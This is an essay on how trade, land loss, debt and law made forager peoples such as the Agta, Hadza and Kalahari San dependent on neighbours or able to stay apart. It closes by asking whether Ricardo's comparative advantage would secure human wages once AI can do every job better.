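The arrangement helped both sides. A hunter needs food on days when he catches nothing, while a farmer needs extra hands mainly at planting and harvest. Because they need help at different times, each has to trust the other to return it later, and people trust a father or brother more easily than a stranger. But a client who owes loyalty to one farmer cannot easily take his honey to whichever farmer offers most, so his patron has less reason to offer a good price.

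Long-lasting exchange also required a product that the neighbours wanted and could not easily get for themselves. Farmers could have gathered honey, resin or rattan, but they would have neglected their fields and found less than people who had grown up in the forest. Merchants in the Malay Peninsula were probably shipping forest products to China by the fifth century. Carl Hoffman argued that this kind of demand even turned some farmers into foragers, and that the Punan of Borneo descend from farmers who moved into the forest more than a thousand years ago to collect goods for Chinese traders.

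The nature of their work probably also protected foragers from forced labor. An overseer cannot watch a man following bees through miles of forest, and a man forced to go could walk away. It is much easier to pay him for each jar of honey he brings back, which removes the need to control how he spends his day. Field work is easier to supervise because a farmer can see from the edge of the field who is weeding. This protection had limits, since slave raiders preyed on forest peoples in the Malay Peninsula.

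Being able to return to the forest also gave foragers bargaining power. Suppose that a day of an Agta man's work adds 6 kilograms of rice to a farmer's harvest, and that he could instead spend the day collecting wild food worth 2 kilograms of rice to him. Any wage between 2 and 6 kilograms leaves both better off. If several farmers compete for his help, the wage will be nearer to 6, and if he has only one patron, it may be nearer to 2. It cannot stay below 2, because he would do better in the forest. Now suppose that the forest is cut down and a day's foraging yields food worth only half a kilogram of rice. His work still adds 6 kilograms to the harvest, but a single patron can offer him 1 kilogram and he will accept it.

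Even a temporary exit can have this effect. A farmer whose crop is ripe may be able to wait only a week or two for help. The Baka couples lived on wild food for 20 days in good health, so they could have outwaited such a farmer even if Headland and Reid were right that the forest cannot feed people all year round. The wild yam question therefore matters less for bargaining than for whether foragers could live entirely without farmers.

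The option to leave is also real only if people keep the skills to live by foraging. Many did so by moving back and forth between village and forest, as the Mbuti did. Stiles borrows the term "bicultural oscillation" for this. Polly Wiessner found that Ju/'hoansi families who had lived closely with outsiders could return so completely to foraging that nobody could tell how they had lived before.

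### How trade turns into dependence

Thomas Headland and his wife Janet began living with the Casiguran Agta in 1962 and kept returning for four decades, so this is one of the few cases in which someone observed foragers losing the option to live by foraging. Headland's *Basketballs for Bows and Arrows*, an article for the indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival, divides the Agta's twentieth century into three periods. They lived by hunting, gathering and trade until 1964, moved gradually towards wage labour until 1979, and from 1980 became landless peasants.

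Loggers caused most of the change. In 1962, 80 per cent of the surrounding mountain forest was closed-canopy old growth, and by the end of the century only 3 per cent of that old growth was left. By the end of the 1970s, more than 40 logging firms with close to 10,000 workers were operating in the province. Settlers followed them. In 1900 there were about two farmers for every Agta around Casiguran. *Thirty endangered languages in the Philippines* (Headland 2003) puts the ratio in northern Aurora, the surrounding district, at 85 to 1.

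The deer died out, and wild pigs, monkeys and fish became very scarce. The Agta then had little meat to sell and began to buy cheap canned fish. Since about 1990 almost all families have lived on or near farming settlements, where they do casual work for lowlanders. Agta boys used to shoot small birds by the age of ten, but young men now cannot make or use a bow. Even if the forest grew back, they would need somebody to teach them before they could live as their grandparents did.

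The decline of the Casiguran Agta only partly tracked the loss of their forest. They numbered 1,000 in 1936, 800 in 1962, 617 in 1977 and 609 in 1984, and have stayed at around 600 since. By 1962 they had already lost a fifth of their population, while most of the forest was still standing. The population fell fastest during the shift to wage labour and stopped falling just as they became peasants. In an earlier report for Cultural Survival, Headland blamed the decline on a high death rate. He later believed that Western medicine, which spread among the Agta in the 1980s, had helped to end it.

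Their pay improved as well. By the time of Headland's article, an Agta earned about $2.50 a day in cash for casual labour, which bought almost three times as much as the unhusked rice that farmers had paid in the 1960s. Older Agta told him they preferred their present life to the old one. The wage example above would not predict this for people with a single patron and no forest to return to. Perhaps the settlers and the new road gave the Agta a choice of employers, so that competition between farmers partly replaced the forest as a source of bargaining power.

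The Agta had nonetheless become dependent by the definition used here. They could not live without their employers, who could easily replace them because there were 85 lowlanders for every Agta. A people can therefore become richer and more dependent at once. Headland reports other harms: at least half of Agta adults had become chronic alcoholics, and the Agta had lost control of their land.

The Casiguran Agta are also losing members. In about the 17 years before 2003, 40 per cent of Agta women's new marriages were to lowland men. These women moved away, and none of their children grew up speaking Agta as a first language. Before the 1980s, almost all Agta had married other Agta. The end of the forest trade thus brought the Agta closer to being absorbed into lowland society, which centuries of that trade had not done.

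The Agta lost their way out of the trade and the product they sold at the same time, but foragers can lose one without the other. Farmers stop depending on foragers for a product when they find a substitute or can get it themselves. Farmers who keep enough pigs, for example, no longer need to buy meat from hunters. Around Casiguran, lowlanders began to fish with dynamite, pesticides and electric rods, which let them catch fish without the Agta and left fewer for the Agta to catch.

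Debt can make foragers dependent on a trader even if the forest is intact. Suppose a trader advances a family a sack of rice against next month's rattan. This helps the family by feeding them while they collect. But if he requires them to sell only to him until they have repaid, he can lower the price he pays for rattan, which slows repayment. If he also keeps the only written record, the family cannot show that it has paid. Most Agta could not read in 1962. A family in debt can still go into the forest, but it will have trouble finding another trader to supply it when it comes back.

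Stigma affects foragers more slowly. Stiles places most Pygmy groups in a stage he calls acculturation, when many farmers regard foragers as ritually impure, even though they may need them for blessings or circumcision ceremonies. This stigma restricts foragers to poorly paid jobs. It can also discourage farmers from marrying them, which slows their absorption into farming society. Foragers may therefore remain a distinct people for a long time, though few of them would see being kept apart in this way as a benefit.

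### Did the foragers' goods lose value?

Some economists think trade undermines foragers even when nobody takes their land or cheats them. *The long-term decline in terms of trade and the neolithisation of Northern Europe* (Svizzero, 2015) applies this idea to the Ertebølle, coastal foragers in and around Denmark who lived just north of the farmers' frontier for about 1,500 years. Svizzero proposes that during that time the Ertebølle traded raw materials such as furs, honey and seal fat with the farmers, that these goods gradually bought less food, and that the foragers finally had to take up farming.

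Foragers' terms of trade are the quantity of farmers' goods they get for each unit of their own. Svizzero gives two reasons to expect that these terms fell, one of which concerns supply. As long as good land is plentiful, a farmer can sow more of it and harvest as much for each day's work as before. A trapper takes furs from a limited stock, so the more he has already taken, the longer he must search for the next one. Labour was the only scarce input for both, and Svizzero concludes that the trapper's terms of trade must decline.

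A small example shows a gap in this reasoning. Suppose a trapper at first takes 10 furs a day and trades each for 1 kilogram of grain. Fur animals then become scarcer, and he takes only 5 a day.

| | At first | Later, if the price stays the same | Later, if the price follows the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furs per day | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Grain per fur | 1 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg |
| Grain earned per day | 10 kg | 5 kg | 10 kg |

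Svizzero assumes that prices follow the labour needed. If so, when depletion doubles the time it takes to catch a fur, the fur should fetch twice as much grain. The trapper's terms of trade improve, and he earns what he did before. His income falls only if something keeps the price of furs from rising, most likely a substitute. A farmer who can make a warm coat from sheepskin will not pay double for marten, so depletion can ruin a trapper whose furs have substitutes.

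Svizzero's other reason concerns demand, and comes from a thesis that the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer proposed in 1950 about poor countries that export raw materials. They argued that as people grow richer, their spending on manufactured goods grows faster than their spending on raw materials, so the price of raw materials falls relative to that of manufactured goods. Svizzero assumes that demand for the farmers' food likewise grew faster than demand for the foragers' goods. This seems doubtful, since people who grow richer generally spend a smaller share of their income on food. Furs, amber and honey were closer to luxuries, and farmers with a good harvest may well have wanted more of them.

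Modern price records partly support Prebisch and Singer. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2016) find a downward trend in commodity prices, with breaks, over the whole industrial age. *Terms of Trade Shocks and Economic Performance 1870-1940* recounts that many economists before the Great Depression had expected the opposite, because the supply of land and natural resources cannot easily grow. But grain is a primary commodity too, so we can infer little about the price of furs relative to grain from a fall in commodity prices relative to machines and cloth.

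No prices survive from prehistoric Denmark, and Svizzero acknowledges that there is no reliable evidence that the Ertebølle traded anything for grain or cattle. Axes and pots found in their settlements show that they had contact with farmers, but a few fine axes would not have made them dependent on farmers for food.

The length of the standstill is also a problem for the economic explanation. Rowley-Conwy's *Foragers and Farmers in Mesolithic/Neolithic Europe, 5500-3900 cal BC* describes a boundary between foragers and farmers that hardly moved for some 1,500 years. Svizzero takes this as evidence for a slow economic cause, because rivalry for status among the foragers should have taken effect within a few generations. But a price that halves over 1,500 years falls by only about 1 per cent in a generation, and a slightly better fishing season would outweigh that. Seals and fur animals also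 breed, so hunters who took no more than the yearly increase need not have faced any decline at all. The farmers who moved north around 4000 BCE could have ended the Ertebølle way of life regardless of the price of furs.

In a separate study, Svizzero applies the same mechanism, falling terms of trade, to the Pitted Ware culture, foragers who sold seal oil in southern Scandinavia between 3300 and 2300 BCE. They lived beside farmers for a thousand years without taking up agriculture. If the mechanism operated in both places, either it worked extremely slowly or something else determined whether people kept foraging.

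Svizzero considers three options for foragers who noticed that trade was working against them. They could give up foraging and produce only for sale, they could stop trading and return to their old life, or some could keep trading while others took up farming or a craft. He thinks a return unlikely because the old life produced so little for each day's work. That was perhaps less true of the Ertebølle than of most foragers, since they had rich fisheries and settled villages, and Svizzero himself describes them as affluent.

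The Mlabri of northern Thailand and Laos are the usual example of foragers who have benefited from trade. Svizzero and Tisdell contrast them with the Ertebølle and report that the Mlabri have lived as skilled hunter-gatherers for about 600 years while trading with more settled neighbours.

The Mlabri case is evidence against the claim that trade must impoverish foragers within a few centuries. It does not rule out a slow decline, because 600 years is less than half as long as the Ertebølle lived beside farmers, and nobody recorded what the Mlabri received for their goods in earlier centuries. The Mlabri are also too few to exhaust a large forest or saturate the market for what they collect, so a larger group selling the same things might have done worse.

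The Agta were trading forest goods for rice in the 1740s and still doing so in the early 1960s, although the number of farmers had greatly increased. According to Headland, they stopped selling meat when loggers and settlers had left them too little forest to hunt in. He does not describe a collapse in the price of meat.

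## What makes a refuge last, and what ends it?

The Agta lost most of their forest within a few decades, but other foragers have kept their land for much longer. The dominant economy may be unable to use that land, may not have expanded onto it yet because better land lies closer to its towns, or may be kept out by law or force.

Suppose the land would yield an outsider V a year. Making it usable and getting the produce to market costs C a year, and an outsider who moves in expects to lose P a year to fines, eviction or violence. Outsiders have a reason to come when

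V − C > P.

C is high where outsiders cannot use the land, V is low where they do not want it, and P is high where they are barred from it.

Suppose a hectare of irrigated onions in a dry valley would sell for $300 a year. If pumping the water costs $400, nobody plants onions, and foragers in the valley need no law to protect them. If better pumps cut the cost to $200, a farmer could make $100 a year. A $500 fine for each year he is caught planting will deter him only if he expects to be caught more than one year in five. If wardens catch him one year in ten, the fine costs him an average of $50 a year, so he still gains $50 by planting.

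The better pumps also make the refuge expensive. The foragers' presence used to cost nobody anything, but now somebody has to pay the wardens, and the farmer has to give up his $100 a hectare. The refuge will last only while someone has a reason to bear these costs.

### Three thousand years in the Rhine-Meuse wetlands

Around 5500 BCE, farmers settled on loess, a fertile soil laid down by wind, in the southern Netherlands and nearby parts of Belgium and Germany. North of the loess, the Rhine, Meuse and Scheldt ran through peat bogs, river dunes and coastal marsh, which did not suit their way of farming.

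Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, studied the genomes of 112 people, 44 of them newly sampled, who lived in and around these wetlands between 8500 and 1700 BCE. Ten of the 112 came from communities of 4400 to 3800 BCE that were just beginning to farm. Of these ten, a mother and daughter had only forager ancestry, a third person had 84 per cent, and the other seven had between 37 and 63 per cent.

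For roughly the next 1,500 years, most people in the region had 40 to 50 per cent forager ancestry. In the rest of central and western Europe, the arrival of farming generally reduced that share to below 30 per cent. High forager ancestry therefore lasted about 3,000 years longer in the wetlands than in most of Europe. (Leiden University's *DNA study reveals remarkable stability in prehistoric Low Countries populations* calls forager DNA "predominant" until around 3000 BCE, which is a little stronger than the genomes support.)

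These people did take up farming, but selectively. They lived on dunes and river banks and grew some of their food, but for a long time they got most of it by hunting, fishing and gathering. The delta was poor land for early farmers, but the Leiden archaeologist Harry Fokkens explains that it offered game, fish, fruit and seeds all in one place.

The farmers' share of the ancestry came mainly through women. Women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so mothers supply two thirds of the X chromosomes in each generation. If every founding mother were a farmer and every founding father a forager, farmers would contribute half of their descendants' ancestry overall but two thirds of it on the X chromosome. Olalde and colleagues found that people in the wetlands did have more farmer ancestry on the X chromosome than overall. All 43 early and middle Neolithic men they could compare had Y chromosomes,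 which pass from father to son, of types common among foragers. Of 71 people, 50 had mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, of probable farmer origin.

Olalde and colleagues conclude that forager communities took in farmer women, who probably brought knowledge of crops and animals. The DNA cannot show whether the women came willingly. Marriage has been taking Agta women out of their group, but in the wetlands it seems to have brought women into the forager communities, which is one way a people can mix with its neighbours without being absorbed.

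The refuge ended in stages. Around 3000 BCE people in the western wetlands began to use a simple plough and to farm more intensively. At about the same time a new style of pottery, Corded Ware, arrived from the east. Elsewhere it usually came with migrants descended from herders of the eastern European steppe. People in the wetlands adopted the pottery, but few of the migrants came with it. Of the three people sampled from this period, one had no steppe ancestry and the other two got only 12 to 16 per cent of their ancestry from Corded Ware groups.

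After 2500 BCE the population changed almost completely. The 13 people sampled from the next culture, Bell Beaker, got only 13 to 18 per cent of their ancestry from the region's earlier inhabitants. Since those inhabitants were at most about half forager, the local foragers' contribution had fallen to under 10 per cent. The change may have taken longer than it appears to, because several centuries could separate the last people sampled before it from the first sampled after it.

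Olalde and colleagues do not know why the newcomers moved. The plough alone cannot explain why the population was replaced, because it arrived some five centuries earlier and the locals were using it, though it may have made the land more attractive. The newcomers settled in the same river valleys and on the same kinds of dunes as the locals, and they combined farming with hunting. Olalde and colleagues infer that they either came from a similar landscape or learned from the locals how to live in this one.

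Svizzero and Tisdell argue that foragers are more secure the harder it is for farmers to enter their niche, and they count lack of knowledge as a barrier along with climate and soil. The delta fits this argument well because it kept out farmers who knew how to work loess but not people who knew how to live beside a river.

### Do surviving foragers live on poor land?

Many anthropologists have assumed that farmers took the good land and the remaining foragers live on what was left. Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe tested this in 2007, in *How marginal are forager habitats?* They measured land by its net primary productivity, the plant matter produced in a year minus what the plants use for their own upkeep. Satellites can estimate this anywhere on Earth.

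Porter and Marlowe used a standard sample of 186 pre-industrial societies, chosen so that few are closely related. The 36 forager societies lived on land that produced an average of 600 grams of carbon per square metre a year, compared with 737 grams for the other 150. Productivity varied so much within each group that the difference was not statistically significant. Porter and Marlowe attributed the gap mainly to foragers in the far north, where nobody can farm, according to a passage quoted on the archaeology blog A Very Remote Period Indeed (2006).

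Given these averages and this much variation, the true gap between the foragers' land and the farmers' could plausibly be anything from zero to about 300 grams, so the result does not show that the foragers' land was as good.

Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues, in *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?*, repeated the test in 2019 on the same 186 societies. They averaged 15 years of satellite data instead of 5, corrected the map positions of 28 societies, and measured productivity within both 15 and 120 kilometres of each society. Foragers' land again did not differ significantly in productivity from that of small-scale or intensive farmers. Herders had the least productive land. The Ju/'hoansi, perhaps the best-known foragers, were an extreme case, with land about a third as productive as the model predicted for foragers at their latitude. Anthropologists who generalised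 from them would have underestimated how productive foragers' land usually was.

Four years later, Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, found the opposite. Across 1,188 societies, foragers lived on significantly less productive land than people who farmed or herded, even after controlling for language family and continent. The difference also appeared in the standard sample, so the larger number of societies cannot be the whole explanation. Medupe and colleagues counted a society as foragers if it got less than 16 per cent of its living from farming, whereas the earlier tests drew the line at 10 per cent. The finding is not firm, because it reverses when researchers classify societies differently.

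Both teams also doubt that plant growth is a good measure of habitat. A rainforest scores highly, but most of what grows there is wood and leaves that people cannot eat. The measure also leaves out fish. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 forager societies more than 50 degrees from the equator, and 11 of them relied on fishing.

The sample also has survivorship bias. Foragers once lived along the Nile, the Ganges, the Yangtze and the Mississippi, but other societies had occupied those valleys long before anybody could study foragers there. Comparing the foragers and farmers in the sample is therefore a poor way to estimate how much good land foragers had already lost.

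A refuge depends more on whether farmers can use the land than on how much grows there. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, intensive farmers seldom lived at low densities even where plant growth was low, while foragers on such land usually did. Medupe and colleagues suggest that the farmers could irrigate from a river or spring. The Pokomo of Kenya, for example, farm intensively in semi-desert because they live along the Tana, the country's largest river. A forager band 50 kilometres from the river might live on equally unproductive land and have no contact with farmers.

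Too much rain can also keep intensive farmers away. Only four of the societies Medupe and colleagues studied farmed intensively at the highest levels of rainfall, and all four lived in mountains, where the water runs off. In wet lowlands, farmers face weeds, pests and disease. In Africa, the clearest obstacle was the tsetse fly, which spreads a disease that kills cattle. Elephants and malaria also seemed to discourage intensive farming, but those effects were not statistically significant.

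All of these barriers have weakened. Medupe and colleagues point out that many parts of Africa where people recently foraged or kept small gardens now have intensive farms. Motor-driven drills reach groundwater, chemical campaigns kill tsetse flies, and electric fences keep elephants off the crops. Hunters with guns also killed most of the elephants. Sub-Saharan Africa could support an estimated 27 million elephants before guns spread there, and had about 415,000 in 2016. Each of these inventions made some of the foragers' land worth taking, though none had anything to do with foragers.

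### The Hadza of northern Tanzania

The Hadza live around Lake Eyasi, on the floor of the Rift Valley. They were never especially remote. In *The global process and local ecology*, Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell describe driving six hours from an international airport to reach people who lived largely by hunting and gathering. Neighbours have traded with the Hadza since written records began. Marlowe (2005) says that the Hadza mainly exchanged meat and honey for iron and tobacco, and that this contact changed them surprisingly little in a century.

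Dryness did more than distance to keep farmers out. Much less rain falls on the valley floor than in the highlands around it, and most successful farming there depends on irrigation. Tsetse flies in the bush also endangered cattle. Old stone irrigation channels show that farmers had tried the area in earlier centuries, but in about 1910 few farmers, if any, lived in what the Hadza regarded as their country.

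Outsiders have moved in at an increasing rate since then. By the early 1990s, according to Blurton Jones and colleagues, a river delta in Hadza country had an onion industry, with trucks coming every day. Charcoal traders had cut down most of the trees and berry groves in the valley above it. Gemstone miners had come, and herders and farmers had settled in two of the main Hadza districts. The government also tried several times to settle the Hadza in villages, but no attempt lasted long, and every generation still learned to live in the bush.

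Most of this loss came from crowding. No single herder or onion farmer took the Hadza's country, and each may have had nowhere better to go. But a waterhole that cattle use every day no longer attracts game. The Hadza population was growing quite fast at the time, so low birth rates or people leaving for the towns cannot explain the loss.

By the mid-2020s there were about 1,000 Hadza, but only 150 to 200 still lived by hunting and gathering. The Hadza had lost more than 90 per cent of their territory in recent decades. These figures come from the Dutch newspaper Trouw, as summarised by REDD-Monitor in *Investigative report on the Yaeda-Eyasi Landscape REDD project in Tanzania*. REDD-Monitor is a blog that opposes carbon offsetting, but its case against offsets doesn't depend on how many Hadza hunt.

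#### Land certificates and carbon credits

The Hadza's legal position improved as their territory shrank. Forest Trends' *Things White People Like* recounts that they formally established two villages to claim communal rights under land reforms of the 1990s. In 2006 a safari company from the United Arab Emirates threatened to evict Hadza from part of their land. It withdrew the next year after the Hadza campaigned against it with help from the Ujamaa Community Resource Team, a Tanzanian land-rights organisation. In 2011 the Hadza obtained a Certificate of Customary Right of Occupancy. Cultural Survival explains that individuals and companies had used such certificates before, but the Hadza's went to the whole community.

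A certificate gives its holders the right to exclude others, but they still have to find trespassers and have them removed. Since the early 2010s, the money for this has come largely from carbon credits. The company Carbon Tanzania sells credits for forest that the villages leave standing, under a type of scheme called REDD ("reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation"). Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that clearing the trees would have released.

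*The Yaeda Valley REDD Project*, an early project document, describes a scheme covering roughly 20,000 hectares, with up to $54,000 a year for the community. The scheme has since grown to about 108,500 hectares and eleven villages, most of which belong to Datoga herders. According to Carbon Tanzania's *Annual Report* (2025), communities had received a total of $1.67 million by February 2025. The money pays for classrooms, clinics, school fees and village scouts, who patrol for new fields, cattle enclosures and poachers. The company reported that the land certificates remained in force and that very little land had been cleared.

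It also reported two problems. One village, Qangdend, left the scheme after people cleared forest there and some of its leaders became interested in expanding farmland. The project gave up about 2,000 hectares of the village's grazing land, though the Hadza area within the village is still protected. The second problem was that the increase in wildlife attracted more poachers, and the extra patrols burdened the communities.

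The buyers who cover much of the cost are mostly far away. Safari operators, an airline and other firms buy credits to offset their emissions or to tell customers that they have done so. A Swiss broker, MyClimate, bought about nine tenths of the credits sold in the year to February 2025. REDD-Monitor reports that MyClimate paid €4.75 a credit in 2022, and that the communities get about 60 per cent of Carbon Tanzania's sales. At those rates, the year's 166,392 credits would have brought the communities around €470,000, or some €43,000 per village. That is a useful income for a village, but it would be at risk if MyClimate lost interest.

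The forest earns credits only if somebody would otherwise have cut it down, so land that nobody wanted would earn nothing. Simon Counsell, a former director of the Rainforest Foundation UK, suspects that the project exaggerates the threat, in which case each credit represents less than a tonne. Carbon Tanzania denies this. If Counsell is right, the Hadza may have faced less danger than the project claims, but buyers could decide that the credits are worthless, which puts the Hadza's income at risk.

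It is also unclear how well the Hadza understood what they were agreeing to. Over 270 attended a two-day meeting about the project in 2010, but a 2012 assessment recorded that prominent Hadza felt they did not understand the project well enough to advise others. The hunters Trouw's journalists met did not know anyone was selling credits from their land.

The project was still running in December 2025, when *A Voice for the Trees* (Brajcich, 2025) presented Hadza and Datoga people who said it had helped them keep their land. Brajcich wrote for Sustainable Travel International, which buys credits from the project, so the choice of speakers probably favours it. Herders and indigenous groups across the border in Kenya were more worried. *Indigenous groups fear carbon projects could deepen land loss* (Kibii, 2026) reports that in May 2026 their representatives warned that carbon projects were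 becoming a new way to take land from communities, and complained of long delays in registering communal land. Until a community holds a title and can negotiate with a carbon company itself, somebody else may sign the contract.

### The Central Kalahari

A law can create a refuge, but the government that administers it can still empty it. In 1961 the British colonial administration of what is now Botswana set up the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, an area larger than Denmark. One of its purposes was to let the San people who lived there, relatives of the Ju/'hoansi, go on hunting and gathering. Few others wanted the land, which has almost no surface water, so the administration gave up little by protecting it.

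After independence, Botswana's government decided that people did not belong in the reserve, and it moved most of the residents to settlements outside in 1997 and 2002. In 2002 it also stopped delivering water and food to those who stayed, and withdrew their hunting licences. The government argued that the residents now kept livestock and grew crops, which it thought incompatible with wildlife conservation, and that serving so few people in such a remote place was too expensive.

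Campaigners suspected the real reason was diamonds, because prospectors had found a deposit in the reserve in the early 1980s. The government denied it. A mine opened there in 2014 but stopped operating within a few years. It occupied a tiny part of the reserve, so the government would not have needed to remove everyone just to mine the diamonds, although a mining company may prefer land without residents.

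More than 200 of the San went to court. In December 2006, in *Sesana and Others v Attorney General*, the High Court of Botswana ruled that they had lawfully occupied the land and that the government had deprived them of it without their consent. It also found that the government had acted unlawfully by refusing them hunting licences and by requiring permits to enter the reserve. But two of the three judges held that the government had been entitled to stop providing water and other services and did not have to restore them.

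The San thus won the right to live in the desert, but they had no water supply there. The government applied the ruling narrowly, letting only the people named in the case and their young children return without a permit. It issued no hunting licences and would not let residents use a borehole it had sealed. They sued again, and in 2011 the Court of Appeal allowed them to reopen the borehole and drill others at their own expense. In 2014 Botswana banned nearly all hunting for several years, which again made their livelihood illegal.

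The San bore most of the burden of protecting this refuge. They spent years in court, though foreign donors paid much of the legal bill. The officials who opposed them lost nothing personally by delaying. The court could rule that the San had rights, but it depended on the government that had opposed them to carry out the ruling.

The dryness that had once protected the San also made them vulnerable. Their grandparents had moved in small groups and got much of their water from melons and roots. But by 2002 many residents had lived near the borehole for years, so the government could make them leave by turning off the pump. A people in a refuge can become dependent on outsiders without trading with them.

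### North Sentinel Island

The Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, have less contact with outsiders than almost any other people. Estimates of their population range from a few dozen to a few hundred. They hunt, fish and gather on an island of about 60 square kilometres, and they generally shoot arrows at visitors.

The island belongs to India, which has banned outsiders under a 1956 regulation. The ban extends to the surrounding sea, which Indian vessels patrol. Officials used to land with gifts of coconuts, but ended these visits in the 1990s. India did not prosecute the Sentinelese for killing two fishermen in 2006 or an American missionary in 2018. In 2025 the police arrested another American, who had landed on the beach for a few minutes.

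India bars visits to North Sentinel Island mainly to protect the Sentinelese from disease. The Great Andamanese, who lived on larger islands nearby, numbered several thousand when the British settled there permanently in 1858. Measles, influenza and other infections helped reduce them to a few dozen within a century. The Sentinelese have probably never been exposed to many of these diseases, so one infected visitor could do them more harm than an armed party.

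Protecting the Sentinelese requires little of outsiders. India pays for some patrols, and fishermen forgo a small area of reef. The Sentinelese do without medicine and have no way to ask for help after a storm or in an epidemic. They help enforce the ban on landing, but their arrows would not stop a modern state that wanted the island. They have kept their livelihood and autonomy because India has little to gain from landing there.

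Great Nicobar, an island further south, shows what can happen when outsiders have more to gain. Several hundred Shompen, another forager people, live in its forests, and the same 1956 regulation protects them. But the island is near one of the world's busiest shipping routes. In 2022 the Indian government approved a container port, an airport, a power station and a new town there, partly on land in the tribal reserve. The government says the project will not displace the Shompen. Even so, it would bring a very large number of settlers to an island that had about 8,000 inhabitants at the last census, and the settlers would bring the infections from which India shields the Sentinelese.

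## Does comparative advantage guarantee humans a living?

Okiek hunters could sell honey to Maasai herders because the herders had better uses for their time. Humans might find work beside AI for the same reason. Even if AI could do every job better than any person, its owners would want to use it where it earned the most, and that could leave other work for people. This is comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo described in 1817. It is a good reason to expect that humans would have something to sell, but the price might not cover their food.

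### What Ricardo's argument proves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Two imaginary countries make hotdogs and buns, and one of them, Freedonia, is faster at both.

| Hours of work to make | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
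| 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50.

In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hotdog, so it has the comparative advantage in hotdogs, and both countries gain from trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog. Suppose they agree on 2, and Sylvania sells 15 hotdogs for 30 buns. Freedonia now makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Both end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

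If Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster at everything, it still gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog. The range of possible prices therefore does not change, and Sylvania still saves its five hours. Ricardo's argument proves that Sylvania cannot be worse off with this trade than without any, however productive its partner becomes, provided both countries continue to exist and keep the resources they started with.

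Trade makes Sylvania better off only compared with what it could do alone. If its people would starve without trade, they may still starve with it, because saving five hours in 50 may not be enough.

The assumption about resources matters even more. Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's law did not make trading with Native Americans more profitable for Europeans than taking their land, because "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." In the example, Freedonia gains one hour from trade. If Sylvania's land would save Freedonia two hours, Freedonia does better to take the land and lose the trade. Once Freedonia is a thousand times faster, its gain from trade shrinks to 3.6 seconds, while Sylvania's gain stays the same.

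If the Sylvanians rent their fields, Freedonians can take them over without an army by offering the landlords more. The Sylvanians would then lose their fallback, as the Agta did when loggers and settlers took their forest.

### A ceiling on wages, but no floor

An employer who can use AI will not pay a person more than AI would cost for the same work. A machine-hour is an hour's use of a computer and, for physical work, a robot. If AI needs 0.1 machine-hours to do what a person does in an hour, and a machine-hour costs $2, the person can earn at most $0.20 an hour. If a machine-hour costs $50, the limit is $5.

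Now suppose food for one person costs $6 a day. At $5 an hour, a worker earns this in an hour and 12 minutes. At $0.20 an hour, it takes 30 hours, more than there are in a day. The lower-paid worker may still have a comparative advantage in something, and an employer may be glad to hire them at that wage.

The ceiling also falls as AI improves. If better software cuts the 0.1 machine-hours to 0.01, the most a person can earn falls tenfold at either price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that pay for work with easily measured results falls towards the cost of computing in this way. In the paper's account, pay for work with hard-to-measure results rises as the economy grows, until somebody finds a way to measure them.

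But the price of food would not realistically stay at $6 as machines become cheap, because machines can also plant, harvest and deliver. Suppose the $6 covers $5 of machine work and $1 of farmland rent when a machine-hour costs $50. The table shows what happens when a machine-hour falls to $2, first with the same rent and then with a higher one.

| Machine-hour | Highest hourly wage | Rent in a day's food | Price of a day's food | Hours of work to buy it |
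|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5.00 | $1 | $6.00 | 1.2 |
| $2 | $0.20 | $1 | $1.20 | 6 |
| $2 | $0.20 | $5 | $5.20 | 26 |

Cheap machines lower wages and the machine-made part of food prices by the same proportion, so on their own they would not starve anyone. The danger comes from the rent on farmland. A family that owned its land would pay only the $0.20 for machine work and could earn one person's food for a day in an hour, so Ricardo's conclusion holds for people who keep their land.

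### Could scarce computing power keep wages high?

The best-known case for optimism is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024). Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. He argues that people could still have well-paid jobs, because AI needs computing power, which will always be limited, while human brains and muscles do not.

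In his example, one unit of computing power can do $1,000 worth of medical work in an hour's appointment, while a human doctor can do $200 worth. The same unit could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would therefore give up $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human doctor.

The example fits the wage ceiling. AI needs a fifth of a unit to do the $200 of work the doctor does in an hour, and this costs $400 when a unit's best alternative use is worth $2,000. So the doctor can charge up to $200 without losing patients to AI. But suppose companies build so many chips that a unit's best alternative use is worth only $500. AI can then do the same work for $100, so the doctor can charge no more than $100.

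Smith answers people who expect computing power to become that cheap by arguing that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of what AI produces, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. Scarcity alone does not guarantee this. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), even a fixed stock of computing hardware earns a lasting premium only if people keep wanting more work from it than it can do.

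The larger difficulty, which Smith acknowledges, is that AI also uses things humans need. If a machine-hour is worth $50, the machine's owner can pay a great deal for electricity and land. In the food example, food stayed affordable when a machine-hour was worth $50 because the land rent in a day's food stayed at $1. If data centres pushed that rent up to $100, a day's food would cost $105, or 21 hours of work at $5 an hour. Smith writes that it could then make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI.

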